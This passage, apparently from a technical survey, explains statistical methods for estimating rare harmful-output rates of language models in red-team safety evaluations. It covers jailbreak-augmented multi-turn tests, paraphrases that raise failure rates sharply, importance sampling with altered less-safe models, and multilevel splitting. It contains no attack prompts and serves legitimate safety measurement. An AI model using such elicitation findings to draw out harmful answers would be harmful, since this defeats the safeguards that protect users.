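The same table suggests that Nova Premier's failure rates varied widely between requests. A lower bound more than five points above the simpler test's rate must exceed 5%, which takes at least seven failures in 50. Nova's chemical and biological medians were between one and three failures, so at most 13 of the 28 requests under each scheme could have had seven or more. The maximum across four schemes is therefore 52, exactly the number reported. Unless that number is an error, almost half the requests under each scheme failed at least 14% of the time, even though the medians correspond to rates of only 2% to 6%.

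### Changing the settings

Wang and colleagues also tested how the settings affect their results, mostly using one randomly chosen request. As conversations lengthened from one prompt to nine, failure rates generally rose for Llama, DeepSeek and Claude. The rates changed little for gpt-oss, or for Mistral, which already failed often in short conversations.

But longer conversations have more chances to fail, so a rising failure rate doesn't show that earlier turns weaken the model. If each answer independently had a 10% chance of failing, 61% of nine-prompt conversations would include at least one failure. Salmani and Lewis avoided this problem by measuring the share of safe answers at each turn.

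Another test varied the number of conversations from 10 to 100. Wang and colleagues chose 50 because the bounds seemed to stabilise there. But the interval between them keeps narrowing with more conversations, its width roughly inversely proportional to the square root of their number. With a 40% failure rate, the interval is about 28 percentage points wide for 50 conversations and 14 for 200. Fifty may be a sensible compromise on cost, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty.

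They also repeated one experiment ten times and found little variation in the bounds. The median interval ran from 46% to 75%, which corresponds to about 30 failures in 50. Chance alone should give such a count a standard deviation of about 3.4 failures, or seven percentage points. Repeating the experiment can show whether the procedure is stable, but not whether a bias affects every run, such as a judge that is too strict.

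For one request, Wang and colleagues modified the adaptive rule so that the prompt after each refusal included jailbreak text. Their intervals correspond to 44 failures in 50 for Mistral, 30 each for DeepSeek and Llama, 17 for Claude and 13 for gpt-oss. Wang and colleagues don't list the ordinary adaptive results for that request alongside these, so it isn't clear how much the jailbreak text increased failures.

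### Failure rates and shares of conversations

The path schemes and the adaptive rule make some conversations more likely than others, so a lower bound of 40% on the failure rate under them doesn't mean that at least 40% of conversations are harmful. For example, suppose an endpoint path has two prompts and only two permitted last prompts, one with a single neighbour and the other with nine. Of the ten possible conversations, the one ending at the prompt with a single neighbour has a probability of 1/2, and the other nine have a probability of 1/18 each. If only the first of these is harmful, the failure rate is 50%, although only 10% of the conversations are harmful.

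Random draws make every sequence of prompts equally likely, but the same sequence can fail in one trial and not in the next because of the added text and the model's own randomness. So even with random draws, a failure rate of 70% doesn't mean that 70% of sequences always fail.

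## Estimating failure rates too low to observe directly

Reliably finding a failure that occurs once in 100,000 trials takes about 300,000 uniform trials, and estimating its rate to within 20% takes about 10 million. Researchers have found ways to estimate such rates from hundreds or thousands of answers. Most of these methods need access to the model's internal probabilities, and each depends on an assumption that a small sample can't confirm.

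### Many prompts or many answers

With a fixed budget of answers, an evaluator can send many prompts once each or fewer prompts many times. Suppose they draw n prompts at random from a large pool, take r answers to each, and use the share of failures to estimate the pool's average failure rate. The variance of that estimate is:

variance = σ²/n + W/(n × r)

Here σ² is the variance of the failure rate across prompts, and W is the average of p × (1 − p) over the pool, where p is a prompt's failure rate. The σ² term comes from chance in which prompts the evaluator draws, and the W term comes from chance in how the model answers them. With a fixed budget, n × r is constant, so the W term stays the same however the evaluator divides the answers among prompts. The σ² term shrinks as n grows, so one answer per prompt gives the most precise average.

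Suppose 1% of the prompts fail half the time and the rest never fail, so the average failure rate is 0.5%. With a budget of 10,000 answers, sending 10,000 prompts once each gives a standard error of 0.07 percentage points. Sending 100 prompts 100 times each gives a standard error of 0.5 points, as large as the rate itself. More than a third of the time, those 100 prompts would include none of the risky ones, and the evaluator would report a rate of zero. Repeated answers to one prompt are correlated, so they cause the same design effect as near-duplicate prompts.

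Repeats make more sense when prompts take a lot of resources to produce. If producing a new prompt takes c times the resources of sampling an answer, the best number of answers per prompt is the square root of c × W/σ². In the example, W and σ² are almost equal, so c = 25 would justify about five answers per prompt. Repeats are also the only way to use a larger budget once the evaluator has sent every prompt in a small pool.

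Finding the riskiest prompt requires repeats. Suppose one prompt in a pool of 10,000 fails half the time and each of the others fails once in 1,000. Sending each prompt once would produce about ten failures but wouldn't show which of them, if any, came from the risky prompt. Sending those ten prompts another 20 times each would show this with only 200 more answers, because the risky prompt would fail about ten times and most of the others not at all. However, the risky prompt has a 50% chance of passing the first round, and the second round would then leave it out.

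### Failures that take thousands of answers to appear

Angell and colleagues used most of their budget to sample answers to the same harmful queries repeatedly, collecting 3.13 million answers per model. For some queries, the first harmful answer came only after thousands of refusals. Repeated sampling also changed how the models ranked. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but to more once each query had about 1,000 answers. Even 10,000 harmless answers to a query can't rule out a failure rate of 1 in 3,300.

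Even a rate measured this precisely applies to only one wording of a query. Angell and colleagues had another language model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 queries, with no attempt to defeat safeguards, and estimated the failure rate for each paraphrase. For one hateful query, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated failure rate was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase. Even if the other 24 paraphrases never failed, the average over all 25 would be 1.1%. Sampling more answers to the original wording would not reveal this.

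The highest of 25 estimates is likely to be an overestimate, so picking it exaggerates the difference somewhat, but fresh samples confirmed that the effect was large. For 100 of the queries, the researchers directly sampled 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the paraphrase with the highest estimate. The share of queries with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

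### Drawing from a model that fails more often

Direct sampling would have been too expensive for all those paraphrases, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They made an altered version of the target model that gives harmful answers more often, drew answers from it, and corrected for the difference with a weight:

weight of an answer = (probability that the target model writes it) / (probability that the altered model writes it)

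The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failures' weights divided by the number of draws, including draws that didn't fail. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers from the altered model are failures and that their average weight is 0.001. The target model's estimated failure rate is:

(100 × 0.001) / 1,000 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

The target model itself would probably have produced no failures in 1,000 answers. If all 100 weights are about equal, the standard error is roughly 10% of the estimate. Sampling directly from the target model would require about 1.1 million answers to reach the same precision.

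The estimate is much less reliable if the weights are uneven. Suppose one failure has a weight of 0.1 and the other 99 have weights close to zero. The average weight is still 0.001 and the estimate 1 in 10,000, but the estimate now depends on a single answer, and its standard error is as large as the estimate itself. Without that answer, the evaluator would have reported a rate near zero. Evaluators can't detect uneven weights from the number of failures, which is the same in both cases, so they should report how much of the estimate comes from the few largest weights.

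Weights tend to be uneven across long answers because each answer's weight is a product over all its tokens. If the target model is 3% less likely than the altered model to write each token of a 200-token answer, the weight is 0.97^200, or about 0.002. A larger alteration produces more failures, but many of them are answers that the target would almost never write. Angell and colleagues therefore blended the altered model with the target. They used a tenth of the queries to find the blend that best matched the target's own failures, then used that blend for every query.

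With 1,000 answers per query, their estimates generally agreed with the rates from 10,000 direct answers. They report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling and could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. It also worked for flattering the user and inventing facts, two faults that can follow innocent questions, with a greater advantage for flattery, which was rarer.

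The comparison leaves out queries that never failed in 10,000 direct answers, so it doesn't test the smallest estimates. One such estimate was about 5 in a trillion, for a query whose worst paraphrase had an estimated rate of 1.5 in 1,000. The lower estimate would take too many samples to check directly, and it may be far below the true rate if the altered model rarely writes the answers in which the target fails.

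Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, sample rare answers without building an altered model. They start from one answer, repeatedly propose a new version, and accept or reject each version by a rule that favours rarer text, then reweight the results. They report a 100-million-fold improvement over direct sampling, but they tested the method on unusually complex text, not harmful text. Complexity has a graded score, which shows whether each change brings the text closer to the target. A judge that only labels answers harmful or harmless doesn't provide this.

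### Failures that the altered model doesn't produce

Importance sampling gives the right failure rate on average if the altered model has some chance of writing every failing answer that the target could write. Language models normally give every token some probability, so this condition is easy to meet in theory. But the altered model can still write some failing answers too rarely for them to appear in a sample of practical size.

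Suppose the target model fails in two ways. It gives detailed instructions once in 10,000 answers and reveals private data nine times in 10,000, so its total failure rate is 1 in 1,000. The altered model gives instructions in 10% of its answers but reveals private data only once in a million. In 1,000 draws, the evaluator would see about 100 answers with instructions and, 99.9% of the time, none with private data. The estimate would be close to 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the true rate.

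Those 100 failures would have similar weights, so the standard error would be small and the estimate would look trustworthy. About one test in 1,000 would include an answer with private data. That answer would have a weight of 900 (9 in 10,000 divided by 1 in a million) and would raise the estimate to about 90%. The average over many tests is correct, but almost every individual test gives an estimate that is too low. Drawing from several altered models instead of one makes it less likely that a type of failure will be missed in this way.

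Angell and colleagues' method also needs access to the model's internal parameters, so an outside evaluator can't use it on a model available only through a website or a programming interface. The researchers tested it on single questions, with models that don't write out their reasoning before answering. They explain how to extend it to conversations by multiplying the weights used to correct the sample across successive answers, but each additional turn would make those weights more uneven.

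### Forecasting from the ten riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues start from a set of test prompts and forecast how risky the worst prompt will be in a much larger deployment. The method doesn't require a single test prompt to fail regularly. It converts each prompt's elicitation probability p (its own failure rate) into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. Jones and colleagues rely on a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums: for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls along a straight line once the score is high enough. They fit that line to the ten highest-scoring test prompts:

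ln(share of prompts above the score) = a × score + b

To forecast the worst of n prompts, they find the score that only one prompt in n exceeds. The share is then 1/n, and its logarithm is −ln n, so:

forecast score = −(ln n + b)/a

The final version of this formula in the paper has the wrong sign in front of b, although the line before it is correct.

The formula has a simple interpretation. Every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies ln p by the same factor. Suppose the fitted line gives a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for the riskiest prompt in 100 and 1 in 1,000 for the riskiest in 1,000. In powers of ten, the rate has gone from 10^−4 to 10^−3, so the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. The forecast continues in the same way:

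| Number of prompts | Forecast failure rate of the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−4, or 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 10^−3, or 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 10^−2.25, or 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 10^−1.69, or 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−1.27, or 5.4% |

With the misprinted sign, the same data would give a forecast of about 99% for 100,000 prompts.

For the main test, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each of four Anthropic models, they used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest of another 10,000 to 90,000 would be. Calculating p takes little compute if the behaviour is a single sentence fixed in advance, because researchers can calculate the probability of a given text without having the model generate it. Most of the experiments measured risk this way, so they did not count any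 other answer that would have helped a criminal as much.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, or 86% when 900 prompts were used to forecast 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than tenfold were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

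The average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000. The ten riskiest prompts are the top 1% of 1,000 but the top 10% of 100, which may not be extreme enough for the straight line to apply.

The forecasts underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Even 34% is a concern for a developer relying on one of these forecasts, because underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates in a safety test.

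A deployment can be risky even if no single prompt is very risky, because small chances of failure add up over many answers. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure across up to 500,000 prompts, with one answer per prompt. Their forecasts from 1,000 test prompts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

An evaluator without access to the model's probabilities can estimate p by sampling answers, though this takes much more computation. Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku with 100 to 500 answers per prompt, counting an answer as a failure if it contained a key term. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. But this was an easier test, because the forecasts covered at most 10,000 prompts and the failures had to be common enough to appear in a few hundred answers. Importance sampling could estimate p for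 rarer failures.

All these forecasts assume that the test prompts and the deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both from the same set, so their forecast errors don't include the effect of a mismatch. Real attackers change their prompts when the model refuses, and ordinary users find new uses for it. An innocent paraphrase can change the failure rate so much that even a modest change in how people phrase requests could make a forecast badly wrong.

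Angell and colleagues made a related forecast without fitting a line. If 1% of test prompts have a failure rate above some threshold, the chance that at least one of 100 new prompts exceeds it is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. This method doesn't assume a shape for the tail, but it can't forecast failure rates higher than the highest in the test set. They split their paraphrased queries at random, using 30% as the test set and 70% as the deployment, and the predictions were accurate. But each query had 25 paraphrases, so almost every deployment prompt was a rewording of one in the test set. Keeping all the paraphrases of a query on the same side of the split would have been a harder test.

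### Extrapolating from a less safe version of the model

An evaluator can also extrapolate across versions of a model instead of across prompts. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (a May 2026 post), Pernice and Aranguri blend the target model with a version of it that rarely refuses. To generate each token, they take a weighted average of the two models' scores for every possible next token and sample from the result. The weight, α, ranges from 0 for the less safe version to 1 for the target.

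The procedure for one prompt is:

1. Start close to the target, at α = 0.95, and move towards the less safe version in steps of 0.05, taking ten answers at each step, until at least half the answers are failures.
2. Move back towards the target with a larger sample at each step, and stop when a step produces no failures.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the failure rate and extend it to α = 1.

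Suppose the failure rate is 10% at α = 0.6, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.8. Each step of 0.1 divides the rate by ten, so extrapolating to α = 1 gives an estimate of 1 in 100,000. A few thousand answers would be enough to measure the rates at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8.

Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen 3 4B with requests from HarmBench. They split the prompts that never failed in 100 direct answers into those that failed at least once in 100,000 and those that never did. They measured how well each method's estimates sorted prompts into these two groups. Their method matched direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers.

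This figure measures only how well the method ranks prompts, so it would be the same if every estimated failure rate were 1,000 times too high. The method also did better than importance sampling, but in that comparison importance sampling used answers from the less safe version without any blending, which can produce uneven weights. Angell and colleagues had tuned their blend to avoid this.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, test how accurate the rates themselves are. Their method, ALE, is for a model that has had extra training (fine-tuning) to make some failure rarer. It compares the model before and after this training and extends the difference backwards:

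ln(new probability of a token) = ln(probability before) + α × [ln(probability before) − ln(probability after)] + a constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting α = −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and α = 0 gives the earlier one. Positive values undo the fine-tuning and continue in the same direction, so the failure becomes more common than in the earlier model.

ALE first samples answers at many values of α without judging them. It measures how far the distribution at each value has moved from the earlier model, and uses this to choose one value, called the anchor, at which failures should be common but still increasing steadily. The evaluator then judges 1,024 answers at the anchor.

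A line needs a slope as well as a point, and Reichherzer and colleagues get both from the same batch. The failure rate is the total probability of all the failing answers. Its percentage growth as α rises is therefore the average percentage growth in the probabilities of the failing answers, which the evaluator can calculate from the two models' token probabilities. The estimate for any other value of α is:

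failure rate at α = (failure rate at the anchor) × e^[slope × (α − anchor)]

If the anchor is at α = 4, with a failure rate of 10% and a slope of 2, the estimate for the fine-tuned model is 0.1 × e^(−10), or about 1 in 220,000. With a slope of 1.8, it would be 1 in 81,000. A 10% error in the slope changes the estimate by a factor of 2.7 because the line extends so far from the anchor.

Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE on insecure computer code written by versions of Qwen3-8B. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates from direct sampling. They also compared ALE with a line fitted to four values of α, a method similar to Pernice and Aranguri's, using the same number of judged answers for each. In the 32 cases where both methods gave an estimate, ALE was typically off by a factor of 1.35 and the fitted line by a factor of 2.11.

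These 41 are only the cases with at least five failures in direct sampling, and the lowest rates were a few in 100,000. With five failures, the true rate could be anywhere from a third of the observed rate to 2.3 times it, so chance variation in the direct counts may explain some of the disagreement. The method's accuracy for a failure that occurs once in ten million answers is unknown. Reichherzer and colleagues also used one base model and short pieces of code, so the results may not apply to long harmful conversations.

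### What happens when the failures change

ALE's batch of failures can also provide an importance-sampling estimate, so the two approaches can be compared directly. Reichherzer and colleagues checked how many of the failing programs found by direct sampling also appeared in the batch from the anchor. The table shows five of their 12 results for complete functions. An estimate of 1 would match direct sampling exactly.

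| Failure rate from direct sampling | Share of those failures also found at the anchor | Line estimate divided by direct rate | Importance-sampling estimate divided by direct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 in 10,000 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 1.0 in 10,000 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 0.8 in 10,000 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 39 in 10,000 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 in 10,000 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

Importance sampling was more accurate when the anchor produced nearly all the same failures, but could be far off when it did not. In the top row, its estimate was about 77 times too low. Its 95% interval ran only from 0.8% to 2% of the direct rate, because an interval calculated from sampled failures can't account for kinds of failure missing from the sample.

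The second and third rows come from one coding task and show how such a gap can arise. The earlier model sometimes read a file with an unsafe function, and the fine-tuning taught it to use a safe one. In every failure that direct sampling found in the fine-tuned models, the code used the safe function but didn't handle an error that the function can produce. Undoing the fine-tuning brings back the unsafe function, which makes the old failure common but does little to reveal the new one. The line's estimate was good in one of these cases and eight times too low in the other. The good estimate may have been partly luck, since a trend in one kind of failure doesn't necessarily predict the rate of another.

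Making failures even more common can make the problem worse. In a separate experiment, Reichherzer and colleagues moved the sampling point further from the target model and reweighted the answers. The typical error stayed at a factor of 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low. At a nearer sampling point, a single answer had supplied 99.1% of the corresponding estimate, and that answer did not appear in the new batch.

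Both extrapolation methods need two related models and their probabilities for every possible next token. A developer has these, and so does anyone testing an open model with a suitable second version, but an outside evaluator of a closed model usually doesn't. The methods also assume that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line all the way to the target. This isn't mathematically guaranteed, and the evaluator can't check it near the target without the direct sampling the methods are meant to avoid.

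### Rare inputs instead of rare answers

Importance sampling can also search for rare prompts. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced this problem for language models, after earlier work on image classifiers. In its experiments, the model always outputs its most likely next token, so only the input is random.

The study used three tiny models and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of English words or fragments of code, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. It found the true probabilities by running more than four billion inputs, and kept tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for direct sampling to be useful.

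The most accurate methods used importance sampling. They shifted the random text towards inputs that made the chosen token more likely, then weighted each input by its original probability divided by its new one. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method could be used this way if the evaluator can calculate these weights. A walk with known step probabilities gives the new probability, but the original one is the probability that a real user would send the same prompts, which is much harder to know.

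Like the search for an altered model, this approach fails if the evaluator never finds a failing input. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives an extreme example. It comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work. Suppose a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse. Finding an input that produces a particular code would be hopeless, but estimating that code's probability is easy, because every code is about equally likely.

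Wu and Hilton therefore also tried methods that don't need to find any failures. One splits the model's internal activity just before the output into two parts, treats them as independent, and recombines parts from different inputs, so n inputs give n² combinations. If a failure requires two independent conditions that each occur once in 10,000 inputs, an evaluator could measure how often each occurs and infer a failure rate of 1 in 100 million without ever seeing them together. The estimate would be far too low if the conditions tended to occur together.

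This method was less accurate than importance sampling but better than direct sampling. It needs access to the model's internal activity, and Wu and Hilton tested it only on single tokens. They acknowledge that a filter could easily block a single harmful token, whereas the failures that worry evaluators usually involve long answers or a series of actions.

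## Dropping low-risk branches without distorting the failure rate

In a test of long conversations, an evaluator has to run every turn, even in the many conversations that never come close to failing. The evaluator could save much of this effort by scoring each conversation partway through and dropping the ones that look safe. But there may be so many of these safer conversations that together they contain most of the failures.

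Suppose an evaluator starts 10 million conversations and finishes only the 1 million with the highest scores, which fail at a rate of 2 in 100,000. The other 9 million would have failed at 1 in 100,000. The evaluator sees 20 failures and misses 90, or 82% of the total. The true rate is 110 in 10 million, or 1.1 in 100,000. Dividing the 20 failures by the 1 million finished conversations gives nearly twice the true rate, and dividing them by all 10 million gives less than a fifth of it.

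Dropping conversations at random, with known probabilities, avoids this bias. If each low-scoring conversation has a one-in-ten chance of continuing, about 900,000 continue, and they produce nine failures on average. Counting each of these failures ten times gives 90, and adding the 20 from the high-scoring conversations gives the correct total of 110.

Correct weights make this estimate right on average, but its standard error is 28%. Finishing 1.9 million conversations without scoring would take as much work and give a standard error of 22%. The score is too weak to help, because high-scoring conversations fail only twice as often as the rest. A better score would save effort. If the low-scoring conversations failed at 1 in 10 million instead, random dropping would have a standard error of 26%, compared with 50% without scoring.

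### Rejection sampling and its adaptive versions

Rejection sampling also drops candidates with known probabilities, but does so to change their distribution. Suppose 80% of a pool's prompts are in English and an evaluator wants a sample that is half English. The evaluator can keep every non-English prompt and a random quarter of the English ones, which leaves about 20 of each from 100 candidates. In general, the chance of keeping a candidate must be proportional to its probability under the desired distribution divided by its probability under the original one.

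The simplest method is to keep every candidate that meets some condition and discard the rest, such as graph walks that reach a dead end. This is inefficient when few candidates qualify. If 1% do, the evaluator has to draw about 100 for each one kept.

Gilks and Wild (1992), in *Adaptive Rejection Sampling for Gibbs Sampling*, reduced this waste for distributions of a single number. Their method requires the logarithm of the probability density to be concave, meaning that its graph never bends upwards, as is true of the bell curve. It works as follows:

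1. Calculate the log density at a few points and draw the tangent to the curve at each one. Tangents to a concave curve never pass below it, so together they form a roof over it.
2. Draw a candidate from the distribution that the roof describes.
3. Keep the candidate with a probability equal to the true density there divided by the density under the roof.
4. Whenever this requires calculating the density at a new point, add the tangent at that point to the roof.

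Straight lines between the known points lie below the curve, so the program can accept many candidates without calculating the density. As the program adds tangents, the upper bound they form fits the curve more closely, and the program rejects fewer candidates. Even the first draws follow the correct distribution exactly, because a loose bound only causes more rejections.

Text has no such curve, but a program can still learn from its rejections. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) does this for language models that must write in a fixed format, such as valid computer code.

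Blocking invalid tokens as they come up distorts the distribution of answers. Suppose a model starts half its answers with A and half with B, and 90% of the continuations after A are invalid, while none after B are. Answers starting with A should make up 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or 9%, of the valid ones. Blocking invalid tokens after the model has generated A keeps that share at 50%. Retrying a graph walk from the same last prompt after a dead end causes the same kind of error.

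Parys and colleagues' method, CARS, instead records which beginnings it has proved invalid and how much probability they take up. When the model chooses between A and B again, CARS multiplies the probability of each by the share of its continuations not yet ruled out. Once CARS has recorded everything invalid after A, A has a weight of 0.05 and B has a weight of 0.5, which gives A the correct probability of 9%. Until then, CARS still discards any invalid answer that appears, so the valid answers follow the right distribution from the start.

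In the CARS example, a valid string consists of the digits 0 and 1 separated by single plus signs, and the model writes "0++". Plain rejection sampling would discard this string and might produce it again. An adaptive version that only records its rejections would rule out everything starting with "0++", which removes 9% of the model's total probability. CARS also checks the other tokens the model could have written at each step. No valid string can start with a plus sign or have two digits in a row, so CARS rules out those strings too and removes about 64% of the probability after one sample.

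Parys and colleagues prove that CARS leaves the relative probabilities of valid outputs unchanged and that its acceptance rate never falls. In some of their tests on generating files to test database software, the simpler adaptive version still rejected more than 99% of outputs after 1,000 samples, while CARS rejected 70% to 95% after 100. Parys and colleagues also prove that later samples remove no more probability on average than earlier ones, so a user can stop updating the record once new samples remove little.

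### Why low-risk is different from impossible

CARS can drop a beginning without bias because no valid output can start that way. An evaluator looking for harmful answers can rarely prove this about a beginning. A reply can open with a refusal and then give the harmful content, and most of the *TAF-MED* conversations that began safely later turned unsafe. A program that dropped every conversation as soon as the model refused would miss these failures, however many samples it took.

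An evaluator can stop a walk early and count it as a pass if it can no longer reach a failure. In the graph example where the model fails only if prompt B comes directly after prompt A, this is true of a walk that has not yet failed, has two prompts left, and is at a prompt that is neither A nor linked to A. But the evaluator has to know exactly which sequences cause failures, and would then have little need to test.

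A program can more easily prove that a failure has already happened. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) treat all possible answers to one prompt as a tree that branches at every token. They assume that once an answer becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever tokens follow. The program can therefore stop exploring a branch as soon as the judge flags it and count the branch's whole probability as failing.

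Nazeri and colleagues explore only part of the tree, using a signal from the model's internal activity to steer towards harmful answers. They add up the probabilities of the harmful branches they find. Unexplored branches could only increase this total, so it is a lower bound on the failure rate for that prompt, even if the steering signal is poor. Likewise, the 20 failures observed in the opening example mean that the overall rate is at least about 0.2 in 100,000, apart from sampling error.

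A lower bound can show that a model is too risky, but not that it is safe enough, because the unexplored branches usually hold nearly all the probability and the method cannot rule out that every one of them is harmful. The calculation also requires the model's token probabilities and assumes that the judge's labels are always correct.

### Splitting a rare failure into commoner steps

Multilevel splitting treats a rare event as a chain of commoner ones. It needs a score that rises as an output gets closer to failure, with a failure defined as any output above a final threshold. An output that passes this threshold must also have passed every lower one, so:

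failure rate = (chance of passing level 1) × (chance of passing level 2 after passing level 1) × … and so on to the last level

A typical procedure is:

1. Draw 1,000 outputs and score them.
2. Set the first threshold at the score that the top 10% reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the 100 survivors to get back to 1,000, then change the copies at random, undoing any change that takes a copy below the threshold.
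4. Set the next threshold at the top 10% of the new set, and repeat until the threshold reaches the one that defines a failure.
5. Multiply the shares that passed at each level.

Discarding the low scorers causes no bias as long as the random changes follow a rule that makes the copies as varied as fresh outputs above the threshold would be. The outputs are finished, so the evaluator already knows that the discarded ones aren't failures, and the 10% at each level accounts for them.

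With five levels of 10%, the failure rate is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. If all the samples were independent, the relative error would be:

relative error = square root of [5 × (1 − 0.1) / (0.1 × 1,000)] = 21%

The five levels use 5,000 samples, while direct sampling would need about 2.2 million to be equally precise. In practice, copies of the same survivor tend to stay similar, so the real error is larger. Later levels are also unlikely to find a kind of failure if none of the 100 survivors at the first level could develop into it.

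In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply splitting to prompts, using only the target model's replies. They use a small language model to convert 200 random numbers into a 40-token prompt. Changing the numbers slightly produces a related prompt. They count an extremely long or repetitive answer as a failure, which wastes computing power but isn't harmful in the usual sense.

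For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the top tenth of answers had at least 878 tokens. The next two top-tenth thresholds were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. Of the final 1,000 samples, 33.5% reached the failure threshold of 20,000 tokens, so the estimated failure rate was 0.1^3 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 answers, because each level after the first reused the 100 survivors from the previous level and needed only 900 new answers. In the ideal case, direct sampling would need about 100,000 answers for the same precision.

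Eshra and colleagues also compared splitting with direct sampling in four settings. In each, the average of five splitting runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They don't claim the same accuracy for much rarer failures. The estimates also depend heavily on the prompts. Building the prompts with a different small model changed some failure rates by up to two orders of magnitude, and neither set of prompts represents what people send.

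### Splitting inside the model, and how to score the result

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to the model's internal activity instead of its prompts. It uses Wu and Hilton's test, which measures how often a tiny model's top choice is a particular token when the input is random text.

GA-AMLS starts with patterns of activity from just before the model's output. It scores each pattern by the chosen token's lead over its strongest competitor, or its deficit if it is behind. Each level keeps the higher-scoring patterns and varies them. To keep the variations realistic, the method fits a simple statistical distribution to patterns recorded from ordinary inputs. If the fit is poor at the extremes, the estimate will also be poor, and some of the patterns may not correspond to any real text.

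The main alternative, Wu and Hilton's method of recombining two parts of the model's activity as if they were independent, tended to overestimate the probability, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS was closer to the true probability on average, but its errors varied more from token to token and included some severe underestimates. Importance sampling on the input text often found no triggering input and gave an estimate of zero.

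Comparing these methods requires deciding how bad each kind of error is. Parulekar and Liu propose a scoring rule in which q is the true probability, p is the estimate, and the penalty is:

penalty = integral from q to p of (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. A further weight, which depends on q, makes a given relative error count about equally at every level of rarity. The exponent α controls the penalty for underestimating relative to overestimating. At α = 1.5, the penalty for a tenfold error is about the same in either direction. At α = 2, ignoring ε, the penalty for a tenfold underestimate is 4.8 times that for a tenfold overestimate, and for hundredfold errors the ratio is 26.

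The choice of α changed which method did best. At 1.5, GA-AMLS had the lowest penalty on two of the three models and tied with the recombination method on the other. At 2, the recombination method did better because it seldom underestimated. Parulekar and Liu suggest that audits for catastrophic risk may prefer a method that errs toward overestimating. An evaluator could instead multiply a more accurate estimate by a stated safety factor, so readers would know how much caution it included. For GA-AMLS, the factor would have to be large to cover its worst underestimates.

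The evidence comes from models with one to four layers, and the true probabilities are uncertain. For a token with a probability of 1 in a billion, the reference runs would produce only about four hits, which gives a standard error of nearly 50%. Parulekar and Liu leave failures that take several steps to future work.

### Scoring unfinished answers

Splitting can also happen while the model is still writing, but dropping an unfinished answer is riskier than dropping a finished one, because an answer with a low score at token 20 may still become harmful by token 200. The most useful score for an unfinished answer would be its chance of eventually failing, but that chance is unknown.

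*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to approximate it. The network's output for each partial text, called a twist, shifts the model's choice of tokens towards the target behaviour. Weights then correct for the shift, as in importance sampling.

The network is hard to train when failures are so rare that it has hardly any examples to learn from. *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models*, an August 2026 preprint, addresses this by training in stages. According to *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), the method first targets text that a classifier scores as mildly suspicious, then text with progressively higher scores.

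Xun and colleagues left this method out of their comparison because it needs a graded score. They argue that most real failures are all-or-nothing, since an agent either tries to hack a website or doesn't. Splitting has a similar problem when the judge gives only a few grades. If 97% of answers score zero, no threshold separates the top 10% from the rest.

When Xun and colleagues gave several training methods only yes-or-no labels, none of the methods from earlier work, including a form of twist training, was more efficient overall than fine-tuning the model on examples of the failure. On the rarest failures, the earlier methods often found too few examples to learn from.

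### The weighted ensemble, step by step

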